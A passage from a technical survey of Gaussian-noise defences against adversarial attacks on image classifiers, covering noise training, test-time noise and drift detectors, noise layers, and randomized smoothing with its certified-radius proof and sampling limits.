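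The third change is in the network's gradients. If an attacker repeatedly changes an image to raise an ordinary network's score for "terrier", the result looks like the original picture with grain added. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, ran the same procedure on a ResNet-50 trained with noise on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. They took 300 PGD steps within an l2 budget of 40, which allows clearly visible changes, and averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The images came to resemble the target class. At σ = 1 the procedure tended to produce one coherent object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of objects across the picture.

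A likely explanation is that independent noise hides fine pixel patterns but leaves larger shapes legible, so the network comes to depend more on shapes. Kaur and colleagues left the cause open. Their tests also used a smoothed network, which averages over noise, so the training may not be the only cause. But using one noisy copy per step instead of 20 made the images only a little less developed (one terrier had fewer ears), which suggests that most of the effect came from the trained weights. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the reverse link. They trained classifiers directly to have gradients that look like the object, and these classifiers were more robust to attack.

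### How weak the early attacks were

The 2017 accuracy figures are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a capable attacker. An attack that keeps enlarging its perturbation until the label changes should nearly always succeed against an undefended network, but the paper's version left 52% of such a network's predictions correct. It evidently missed perturbations that would have worked. All of the paper's white-box accuracy tests used versions of FGSM. The paper also used some stronger attacks, but to measure transfer from another network.

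AutoAttack is now a common standard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a set of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic convergence checks. Two are self-tuning versions of PGD with different losses, a third searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses the model's outputs but not its gradients.

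A defence that works against FGSM can fail completely against AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained on single-step FGSM examples with an l∞ budget of 8/255 classified 84.89% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% under AutoAttack. At a budget of 4/255, the same kind of training gave 61.58% under AutoAttack, so the failure sets in abruptly as the budget grows. Even 50-step PGD can overstate robustness. Another training method in the same paper had an accuracy of 51.31% under PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

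In a 2017 comparison by Zantedeschi and colleagues, noise training appeared to work better than adversarial training. Their adversarial baseline was trained on FGSM examples, with an l∞ budget of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, which is larger than 8/255 (about 0.031). The comparison is weaker evidence for noise training because Mądry and colleagues' multi-step method would have been a harder baseline to beat.

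### Comparison with multi-step adversarial training

Ford and colleagues made the fairer comparison by testing both noise-trained networks and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 100-step PGD. Noise training moderately improved robustness to small worst-case perturbations, but adversarial training improved it more and pushed the nearest error farther from the clean image. Noise training did more to raise the noise level at which a network reaches 1% error.

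On CIFAR-10, an l∞ budget of 8/255 allows an adversarial perturbation with an l2 length of up to 1.74, while noise of σ = 0.05 typically moves an image by only 0.05 along any one direction. A perturbation of that maximum length is therefore 35 standard deviations from the original image, and noisy copies will practically never land that far along its direction. Training can still help if what the network learns close to the image carries over to larger distances, but the training objective does not require this.

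Raising σ brings the noise closer to the budget, but the network then struggles to classify the noisy images at all. Ford and colleagues trained and tested CIFAR-10 networks at the same noise level:

| σ | Training accuracy in noise | Test accuracy in noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

At σ = 0.15, the network classified noisy copies of its training images almost perfectly, even though the noise was new each time, but it misclassified more than a fifth of noisy test images. Training had moved the decision boundary away from the training images but not from new ones. Robustness from adversarial training also often fails to carry over from the training set to the test set. Even at σ = 0.25, the 8/255 perturbation moves an image by seven standard deviations of the noise.

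The two methods also share a weakness. Ford and colleagues tested their networks on a benchmark of common image corruptions such as blur, noise and weather. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version, and its first two columns of figures are averages over five levels of severity. Shot noise is the grain typical of photographs taken in low light.

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Most severe fog | Most severe loss of contrast |
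|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 76.6% | 85.7% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 44.2% | 55.3% |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 38.0% | 19.4% |
| Noise, σ = 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 24.0% | 18.0% |

Noise training at σ = 0.1 had the best average, but its accuracy on very low-contrast images fell from 85.7% to 19.4%. Fog and reduced contrast both shrink the differences between pixels, so a network that has learned to ignore small differences as noise may also ignore the object.

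Training on noise may not make a network robust even to slightly altered noise. On ImageNet, a noise-trained network was 57% accurate on images with the benchmark's most severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% accurate on the published versions of the same images, which had been saved as JPEG files. JPEG compression changes the noise in a way that people can hardly see.

### Choosing σ, and what it costs in clean accuracy

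On ImageNet, training with noise lowers clean accuracy slightly, and the drop grows steadily with σ. Ford and colleagues' network scored 75.9% on clean test images with ordinary training, 75.5% with noise of σ = 0.1, 74.2% with σ = 0.4 and 72.4% with σ = 0.8.

Training on noisy inputs appears to reduce accuracy more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. On the mildest fog setting, which barely affects an ordinary CIFAR-10 network (94.9%), the network trained at σ = 0.1 scored 91.5% and the one trained at σ = 0.4 scored 78.9%. The usual ImageNet crop has about fifty times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so on CIFAR-10 the noise averages out less over an object and the same σ destroys more of the picture.

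The share of noisy images in the training set matters too. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) varied this share on CIFAR-10 for σ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Adding noise to as little as 5% of the training images greatly reduced the loss on noisy test images. At σ = 0.1 the loss on clean images stayed low even when much of the training set was noisy, but at σ = 0.5 it began to rise.

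To choose σ, Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 at each of several noise levels and measured its accuracy on ImageNet corruptions. The best value was about 0.5, far more noise than most earlier defenders had used. Accuracy on the corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, or from 42.3% to 47.1% excluding the noise corruptions, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. Drawing σ from a set of five smaller values was no better, with 45.2% accuracy on the corruptions other than noise.

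This loss of clean accuracy is much smaller than the one Ford and colleagues reported at similar noise levels. Keeping half of each batch clean may be one reason. But the networks also differed, and only Rusak and colleagues started with a trained one, so the comparison does not show what caused the gap.

A value of σ that works well for corruptions need not work well against an attacker. Rusak and colleagues ran two white-box attacks, PGD and a method that searches for small l2 perturbations, mainly to check that noise training had not made the network easier to attack:

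| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, l2 budget 0.12 | Accuracy, l∞ budget 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Worst-case independent noise | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Noise training improved accuracy under attack by 8 to 10 percentage points without reducing accuracy on clean images, but the attack budgets were tiny. An l∞ budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level pixel scale, and 31 times smaller than 8/255. The noise-trained network still lost 47 points of accuracy at this budget. The adversarially trained network lost 2, but adversarial training had already reduced its clean accuracy by about 15 points.

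The third row of the table comes from a stronger kind of noise training. Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to generate the noise that caused the classifier to make the most errors, with the noise at each pixel independent of the rest. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to change the resulting classifier's prediction was 136.7, compared with 74.8 after ordinary noise training and 39.0 with none.

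If the boundaries were equally flat in all three networks, the adversarial distance should have grown in the same proportion. But accuracy under attack hardly improved from the second network to the third, so better performance in noise had largely stopped leading to better performance against an attacker.

### Recent tests

Newer experiments tend to combine noise training with another defence, which makes the noise's contribution hard to measure. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) added noisy images with σ = 0.1 to PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under FGSM at a budget of about 8/255 rose from 47.05% to 65.41%. The gain is large, but FGSM is a weak attack. They also added noise of σ = 0.1 to the attacked images before classifying them, so part of the improvement may come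 from testing the network on a kind of noise it had trained on.

Preble and colleagues used a stronger attack, the self-tuning PGD from AutoAttack, on their small clothing classifier. Without noise, accuracy fell to 0% at an l∞ budget of 0.166. Against weak and moderate attacks, input noise of σ = 0.45 worked about as well as noise added to the later layers and shaped to match the effects of an attack. Against strong attacks, shaped noise at the second convolutional layer worked better, and combining it with input noise of σ = 0.25 worked better still. The input noise stayed on during testing, so these results cannot show how well the network would have done with noise only in training.

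Noise training alone would probably not protect a network against AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, found that AutoAttack pushed nearly every model without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. The comparison used weaker attacks for its main results because AutoAttack succeeded too often to distinguish these models from one another. Neither of the two combined experiments provides evidence that a noise-trained network would be an exception.

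## Adding random noise when the model makes a prediction

An adversarial example is a fixed image when it reaches the model. If the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise before classifying it, the model receives an input that the attacker never tried. How often this restores the correct label depends on the shape of the region of misclassified inputs around the adversarial example, and on whether the attacker planned for the noise.

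### What one draw of noise can undo

Suppose an adversarial example lies a distance m beyond a flat decision boundary. Noise moves it towards or away from the boundary by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ, so it returns to the correct side with probability

P(restored) = Φ(−m/σ).

With m = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, the probability that noise restores the correct label is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. Doubling the noise raises it only to 40%, and no amount of noise raises it above 50%. An attacker can also push the example further past the decision boundary. At m = 0.2, noise of σ = 0.1 restores the correct label only 2% of the time.

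If noise restores well over half of a set of adversarial examples, most random steps must lead out of the wrong-class region. The boundary then has to curve around the example, leaving it in a pocket. In high dimensions a slight curve is enough, because the noise moves the image so far. On CIFAR-10, noise of σ = 0.1 moves an image by about 5.5, almost all of it sideways. If the wrong-class region is a ball of radius 100, its surface falls away by 5.5²/200, or about 0.15, over that distance, which is three times the 0.05 needed to bring the example back across the boundary.

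The table compares a flat boundary with this very gently curved one (an average curvature of 0.01), for an example 0.05 beyond the boundary.

| σ | Restored, flat boundary | Restored, curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 40% | over 99% |

This helps to reconcile high recovery rates with the nearly flat boundaries that Ford and colleagues found when they started from clean images. The effect of curvature grows with σ², so at σ = 0.02 it shifts the boundary by only 0.006, which would hardly show in their tests. The direction of the curvature also fits this explanation. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks tend to bend away from the clean image, and therefore around the adversarial example on the other side.

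A second possible reason is that PGD keeps raising the loss past the boundary closest to the clean image, for as long as the budget allows. It may end up in a region whose shape has little to do with that boundary.

The calculation leaves out the noise's effect on the image. Noise strong enough to move an adversarial example out of its small region of misclassified images may also hide the object, so test-time noise can only work well on a model that still recognises noisy images.

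### Strong noise and CLIP

CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions. It can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's feature vector (the list of numbers the network converts the image into) with those of phrases that name each class. Malik, Naseer and Khan (*Beyond False Stability*, 2026) tested noise on a large CLIP model with eight datasets, including pets, aircraft, textures and satellite images.

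Without a defence, the model classified 76.1% of clean images correctly. Under 100 steps of PGD with an l∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0.01%. Adding Gaussian noise of σ = 0.12 to every image raised it to 60.4%. Uniform noise of up to 48/255 per pixel, which has a similar standard deviation (about 0.11), gave 60.5%.

With the uniform noise, accuracy on attacked images was about four-fifths of the accuracy on clean images without noise, well above what a flat boundary allows. The noise also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 10 points, to roughly 65.5%. Attacked images were only about 5 points behind clean images in the same noise, so the noise had removed most of the attack's effect.

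Earlier work had tried random noise on CLIP at about the same strength as the attack and found almost no benefit. The successful noise was much stronger, with a standard deviation nearly eight times the largest change the attacker could make to any pixel.

Malik and colleagues also measured how far noise moves an image's feature vector, which they call latent drift:

τ(x) = ‖F(x) − F(x + noise)‖₂

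where F(x) is the feature vector of image x. Under weak noise, adversarial images drifted slightly less than clean ones. An earlier defence, Test-Time Counterattack, had already used this "false stability" to spot adversarial images. As the noise grew, the two curves crossed, and under strong noise adversarial images drifted much further than clean ones. The same crossover appeared with Gaussian and uniform noise and with random changes to an image's colours and geometry, so the strength of the disturbance seems to matter more than its type.

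Their explanation is that the attack moves the features into a small, fragile region far from where clean images lie. Weak noise leaves them inside this region, where they barely change. Strong noise pushes them out, and they return to roughly where the features of clean images go when noise is added, so the large drift is mostly the distance they move back. In their measurements, the features of attacked images became steadily more similar to those of clean ones as the noise increased, which supports this account.

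Two adversarially trained versions of CLIP showed almost no crossover, and adding noise did not clearly improve their accuracy under attack. This is expected if adversarial training removes the pockets, and Paiton and colleagues also found that it makes boundaries flatter. These results also mean that adding noise to the input at test time does little to help a model that is already robust.

### Using drift as a detector

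Adding strong noise to every image wastes accuracy on the clean ones, so Malik and colleagues used drift to decide which images to treat:

1. Add strong uniform noise (up to 24/255 per pixel) to the image and compute its drift, which takes one extra pass through the network.
2. If the drift is above 0.85, apply a defence.
3. Otherwise, classify the original image as usual.

The detector flagged about 10% of clean images. Using it with added noise as the defence raised the average of clean and adversarial accuracy from 63.0% to 66.6%.

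The strong-noise detector helped other defences more. Test-Time Counterattack changes a suspicious image so that its features move as far as possible from where the attacker left them. Its original detector, which looks for unusually low drift under weak noise, wrongly flagged over a quarter of clean images. Replacing it with the strong-noise detector raised clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2% and left adversarial accuracy almost unchanged, at 69.6%.

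Another method achieved a higher average accuracy. It averages the feature vectors of ten noisy copies of an image, then moves the image's own features to that mean and some way past it. With Gaussian noise and the new detector, it scored 72.9% on clean images and 72.4% on adversarial ones, a few points below the undefended model's accuracy on clean images.

However, Malik and colleagues computed the adversarial examples on the base CLIP model, before applying a defence. They assumed an attacker who uses the public model and doesn't know what the defender has added. The defences they compared had used the same protocol. In effect, the experiment measures transfer from an undefended model to a defended copy with the same weights.

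They argue that the assumption is appropriate because the detector uses noise only to examine the image. But an attacker who knew about the detector could compute the drift and search for a misclassified image that drifts very little. They did try an attack that averages gradients over random draws, which lowered the combined averages by one to three points, but none of the attacks they describe is designed to keep the drift below the threshold.

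For the same reason, the 60% figure is not comparable with the 49.9% scored by the better of the two adversarially trained models. The attacks on that model were computed on its own weights, and no hidden defence disrupted them.

### An earlier detector

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, had already built a detector from a model's response to noise. Their detector looks at the direction in which the class scores move. If the model predicts class y for image x, and f_z is its score for another class z, they compute

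g_z = average over noise η of { [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)] }.

The test statistic is how much class z's score rises relative to the predicted class's score when noise is added to the image. The detector standardises this gain using its mean and spread on clean training images for each pair of classes. It flags the image if any class's standardised gain exceeds a threshold, with thresholds set to flag about 1% of clean images. If an adversarial example sits in a small region surrounded by the correct class, the correct class should gain the most, so the class with the largest gain is also a guess at the correct label.

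The added noise should favour the original class. On CIFAR-10, an adversarial image made with an l∞ budget of 8/255 was about 13 times closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset. Roth and colleagues plotted predictions around adversarial examples and found that, on average, the correct class surrounded each example, while the wrong answers formed a narrow cone along the attack direction.

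The adversarial examples were farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean images were, with an average l2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. If the boundary were flat, noise of σ = 0.1 would move an example at 0.37 back across it only about once in 10,000 draws.

Even so, noise alone generally failed to restore the label. The probability of the original class rose faster than that of any other class, but it never became the highest. CLIP probably gave a different result because it tolerates noise better. Conventionally trained CIFAR-10 networks quickly lose accuracy in noise. Liu and colleagues saw accuracy fall to about 20% when they added noise layers to one. CLIP lost only about 10 points in strong noise, perhaps because the photographs it classifies have far more pixels to average over and its training data were far more varied. A defender can therefore use noise on CLIP that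 would be useless on a small network.

On a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, the test flagged 99.1% of adversarial images made with ordinary PGD and 0.2% of clean ones. A small classifier trained on the standardised scores then relabelled the images, reaching 92.7% accuracy on adversarial images and 96.0% on clean ones. On five ImageNet networks, the test detected at least 99.6% of PGD images made with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

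Roth and colleagues also attacked the defence, computing each PGD step from the average loss over 100 noisy copies. Detection on the same CIFAR-10 network fell to 71.4%, even though the detector now flagged 4.5% of clean images, and accuracy after correction fell to 56.0%. They considered this remarkably high, but more than a quarter of the adversarial examples got past the detector, which is a clear weakness. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that later researchers exposed flaws in the detector by running PGD with an objective designed to target it. Those researchers saw the detector as an example of a common mistake, assuming that a test for some adversarial examples will work for all of them.

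### Noise layers inside the network

Training a network with the noise used at prediction time can make it more tolerant of that noise. Liu and colleagues did this in Random Self-Ensemble, which has a noise layer before every convolution. On CIFAR-10 they mostly used σ = 0.2 at the input and σ = 0.1 before the later convolutions, and averaged the class probabilities over 50 forward passes.

They tested it with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the image x′ that minimises

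‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · g(x′)

where g measures how far the image still is from fooling the model. A larger c puts more weight on success and less on keeping the change small. They adapted the attack's objective to the random layers, so this attacker did know about the noise. The table gives accuracy under attack for a VGG-16 network that scores about 92% on clean images. The noise-training column is the defence of Zantedeschi and colleagues, with σ = 0.05 and capped activations.

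| Attack strength c | No defence | Noise training | Random Self-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.4% | 75.1% | 90.0% |
| 0.03 | 8.9% | 47.9% | 86.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 20.7% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 13.5% | 34.8% |

Leaving the noise on at test time accounted for part of the gain. A version trained with noise but tested without it did worse under weak attacks.

Averaging over 50 runs was about 8 points better than using a single run, except against very strong attacks. The single run did better once the average l2 perturbation exceeded 0.93. Liu and colleagues suggest that most of the random networks are wrong at that strength, so a majority vote discards the few correct answers. This agrees with the one-draw calculation, which predicts that averaging helps when a single draw restores the label more than half the time and hurts otherwise.

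None of these results used adversarial training. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, PGD-based adversarial training did slightly better but took about ten times as long. The gap looks larger against PGD attacks, where Rakin and colleagues list Random Self-Ensemble at 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, compared with 46.1% for a network with adversarial training alone. The networks had different architectures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

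### Noise that the network learns to scale

In Parametric Noise Injection, Rakin and colleagues replace a weight or activation v with v + αη, where η is Gaussian noise and α is a scale learned separately for each layer. The gradient for α is the sum, over the layer, of each noisy value's gradient times the noise added to it. Each α starts at 0.25 and is trained along with the network's weights.

Ordinary training drives α almost to zero, so the method depends on adversarial training. Rakin and colleagues minimised the average of the loss on clean images and the loss on PGD examples. The noise also had to be on while PGD computed those examples. When they switched it off for that step, α grew to 5.86 in one layer and accuracy under PGD was only 18%. With the noise on throughout, α settled at 0.77 in one layer and below 0.15 in all the others.

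The results for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, with noise on the weights and a budget of 8/255, were:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 39.1% |
| Adversarial training with learned noise | 84.9% | 45.9% |
| The same network, with the noise off at test time | 85.5% | 31.5% |

Adversarial training accounts for 39 of the 46 points. The learned noise seems to add the other 7, but even that gain is doubtful, because with its noise switched off the network is almost 8 points less robust than one that had adversarial training alone (last row). Noise on the inputs or activations gave the same pattern. Training with noise had evidently not made the weights more robust, so the benefit had to come from the randomness during the attack.

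Random noise can seem to make a network harder to fool when it only gives the attacker unreliable gradients. Rakin and colleagues argued that this does not explain their method's robustness. The method showed none of the five warning signs on a widely used checklist, such as single-step attacks beating iterative ones, and it still outperformed adversarial training when they increased PGD to 100 steps.

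Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, used the same method as a counterexample to the checklist. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Adversarial training alone gave 50.9% accuracy under PGD, and adding learned noise to the weights raised it to 60.6%. When they averaged the attack's gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise. In all 16 such comparisons, which covered two budgets, two architectures and several ways of sharing α, the noisy network was less accurate than its baseline under the averaged attack.

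It is a little surprising that the noise reduced robustness. It probably did so by weakening the adversarial examples used in training, since these came from the same unreliable gradients. Training on weaker examples would explain why the noisy ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images (82.0%, compared with 78.1%) but less robust.

### Correlated noise in the activations

The methods above add independent noise to each value, whereas Preble and colleagues shaped the noise to match the effects of an attack. They ran clean and attacked images through a trained network and computed the covariance of the differences in one layer's activations. They then added Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers on clean images. The noise is largest in the directions where an attack disturbs the layer most, so the later layers learn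 to ignore those directions.

In their small clothing classifier, with noise of equal average variance at the second convolutional layer, accuracy under self-tuning PGD at ε = 0.10 was:

- 54% with the full covariance;
- 37% with the right variance for each activation but no correlations;
- 26% with equal, independent noise.

At the first convolutional layer, noise without correlations did best at this budget (56%), while noise with the full covariance scored 49%.

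Preble and colleagues got similar robustness when they computed the covariance from the activations' response to Gaussian noise on the input rather than their response to an attack. This version was slightly worse against weak attacks (69% versus 72% at ε = 0.04) and better against strong ones (33% versus 25% at ε = 0.18). The directions that matter therefore seem to be those in which the network amplifies small disturbances in general.

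Some of the improvement is probably genuine, because noise shaped to match motion blur raised accuracy on heavily blurred images from 30% to 64%, and blur involves no gradients for the noise to disrupt. The evidence from attacks is weaker. Against Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, the advantage of the full covariance was much smaller and appeared only at the largest budgets. If correlated noise made the classifier more robust, it should have helped more there. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean images.

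### Noise combined with filtering, and shifts in place of noise

If noise works by moving an example out of a pocket, it should fail when the wrong-class region is large and round. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, argue that filtering has the opposite weakness. Their idealised filter pulls any altered image back towards a natural one, which works if the wrong-class region is far from the clean image, whatever its width. The filter fails when the region is a thin filament that comes very close to the clean image, but noise easily moves an example out of a filament. Using both should cover more cases than either alone.

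Their bilateral filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths the image without blurring its edges. They added noise and then applied the filter, both in training and at test time, with a standard CIFAR-10 network that had no adversarial training. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 (an l∞ limit).

| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with gradients averaged over the noise |
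|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The filter had almost no effect on accuracy by itself, but adding it to the noise raised accuracy by 11 points. This fits the theory, though the filter may also just be removing some of the noise before it reaches the network. When the attacker averaged the gradients, the accuracy of both noisy versions fell by roughly half, so about half of their apparent robustness depended on the attacker following one noisy gradient at a time.

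In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shift the image by a few pixels in each direction instead of adding noise to it. They compute the features for each shifted copy, realign them and average them. The method is named after stochastic resonance, a signal-processing technique that recovers fine detail by averaging many slightly disturbed measurements. Averaging preserves the object's features because they line up again, but the attacker's perturbation depends on exact pixel positions and affects each copy differently. If these effects are uncorrelated, averaging over N shifts reduces them by a factor of about √N. Shifts of up to one pixel in each direction give nine copies, which reduces the effects about threefold.

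The method needs no training and has almost no effect on clean accuracy, which fell from 85.0% to 84.9% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Gaussian noise usually lowers clean accuracy more, because it destroys detail that a shift preserves.

### How much adversarial training contributes

Three of these methods have been tested in combination with adversarial training, both against attacks that account for the defence and against attacks that don't. The rows use different datasets, networks and attacks, so results are best compared within a row.

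| Addition | Adversarial training alone | With the addition | With the addition, attack allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weight noise, ImageNet (100 classes) | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| Noise and filter, CIFAR-10 | 64.4% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| Shifted images, CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 55.2% | 52.4% |

All three additions appear to raise accuracy by about 9 percentage points against an attack that ignores them. When the attack takes the addition into account, learned noise leaves accuracy lower than it was without the noise, while the other two still add about 6 points. In every row, the network already had most of its accuracy before the addition. The same combination of noise and filtering reached 70.9% on an adversarially trained network and 18.9% on a smaller one without adversarial training.

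The remaining 6 points may still slightly overstate the benefit of noise and filtering. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter hides useful gradients from the attacker, because much of the advantage at large budgets disappeared when they used an attack designed to get around this. At the standard budget, the defence still improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points under this attack and three others, but one network gained only about 2 points under the averaging version of AutoAttack. The gain was also smaller for larger models. Their largest network scored 73.0% under the averaging version, compared with 71.4% for an earlier network of the same size under ordinary AutoAttack, though the earlier network had trained on three times as much synthetic data.

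## Averaging predictions over many noisy copies

When a model is only trained with noise, or noise is added once at test time, the evidence for its robustness is that the attacks tried against it failed. Randomized smoothing takes the most frequent prediction over many noisy copies of an image and proves that no perturbation within a certain l2 distance can change it.

The method starts from any classifier f, known as the base model. The smoothed classifier g is

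g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P[f(x + ξ) = c],

where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A tiny change to an image can change f's answer completely. But g depends on f's answers over a whole cloud of points, and a small shift leaves most of the cloud in place. With σ = 0.5, the noise distributions around an image and around a copy shifted by 0.1 overlap by 92%, however many pixels the image has.

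Lecuyer and colleagues published the first guarantee of this kind, using inequalities from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. They also trained the first ImageNet classifier with provable robustness. Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee with tools from information theory. Both guarantees were loose: the smoothed classifier is always more robust than they indicate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the largest radius that anyone can prove from the class probabilities alone in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

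### The certified radius

Suppose that f assigns a noisy copy of x to class A with probability pA, and to any other class with probability at most pB. Then g returns A for every input within an l2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x. The theorem assumes nothing about f. With two classes, pB is 1 − pA, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). For σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

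The two-class proof looks for the worst base model that fits what the defender knows. Fix a perturbation δ of length ‖δ‖.

1. The region that f assigns to A has probability pA under noise centred at x. The prediction at x + δ is still A if this region has a probability above one half under noise centred at x + δ.
2. At any point z, the density of the shifted noise divided by that of the original noise is exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ²). This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance.
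3. The worst f therefore gives A the points where the ratio is lowest, which fill a half-space behind a plane perpendicular to δ. Any other region with probability pA at x swaps some of these points for points with a higher ratio, so it is more probable at x + δ. This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.
4. For the half-space to have probability pA at x, the plane must lie σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x. Moving the centre of the noise towards the plane by ‖δ‖ lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).
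5. That is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With more than two classes, the same argument shows that a perturbation δ lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most the same amount. The gap between them can therefore shrink by up to 2‖δ‖/σ, which is why the general formula has a factor of one half.

The bound is tight because the half-space in step 3 is a possible base model. For any perturbation longer than R, some base model f matches the observed probabilities exactly, but its smoothed version predicts a different class after the perturbation. Proving a larger radius therefore requires more information about f.

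The two-class formula is the same as the earlier one for the distance to a flat boundary, with the error rate in noise μ equal to 1 − pA. The earlier formula gave only an estimate of the distance, but for the smoothed classifier g it gives a lower bound that holds for any boundary, since a flat one is the worst case. If f is linear, g and f are the same classifier, and R is the exact distance to the boundary. If f is not linear, it may still misclassify points very close to x, because the theorem applies only to g's predictions.

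### Estimating the radius by sampling

The exact value of pA is out of reach for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify a few noisy copies (they used 100) and take the most frequent class as the candidate A.
2. Draw a fresh, much larger set of copies (100,000) and count how many f assigns to A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA, a value that the true probability exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
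4. If the bound is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Each certificate therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get label A at σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.63, almost the full 0.64. With only 100 copies, 90 of them labelled A, the radius is just under 0.4.

The algorithm also assumes that every vote against A went to a single rival, which can make the computed radius much smaller than necessary. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.6 and a strongest rival at 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38, while the simplified one gives only 0.13. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recovers some of the difference by using less conservative confidence intervals for several classes. On ImageNet, its correction typically covers only three to five classes instead of all 1,000, and the method needs no extra passes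 through the network.

The number of samples also limits the certified radius. If all n copies get label A, the lower bound on A's probability reaches its maximum, which is 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9% confidence. For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, even for a model that gives the same answer everywhere and whose true radius is therefore infinite.

| Noisy copies | Largest certifiable radius | The same at σ = 0.5 |
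|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, and reaching 5σ takes about 24 million.

Prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues' predictor abstains unless the leading class is clearly ahead of the runner-up. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain at a high rate by using a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which can leave the vote almost tied. The theorem allows this because it rules out only wrong labels inside the radius.

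The vote must also include every noisy copy. Some systems discard copies on which the base model is unsure, and Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that this can invalidate the certificate. In their one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the system keeps a noisy copy only if it falls below −1 (class 0) or above 1 (class 1). For an input at −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the votes from the kept copies, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. This is too large, because the decision boundary is at 0, only 0.1 away. The error arises because the share of copies kept changes as the input moves. Counting the discarded copies in the denominator gives class 0 a probability of 18.4% and class 1 a probability of 13.6%, and the general formula then gives exactly 0.1.

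### Making the base model accurate in noise

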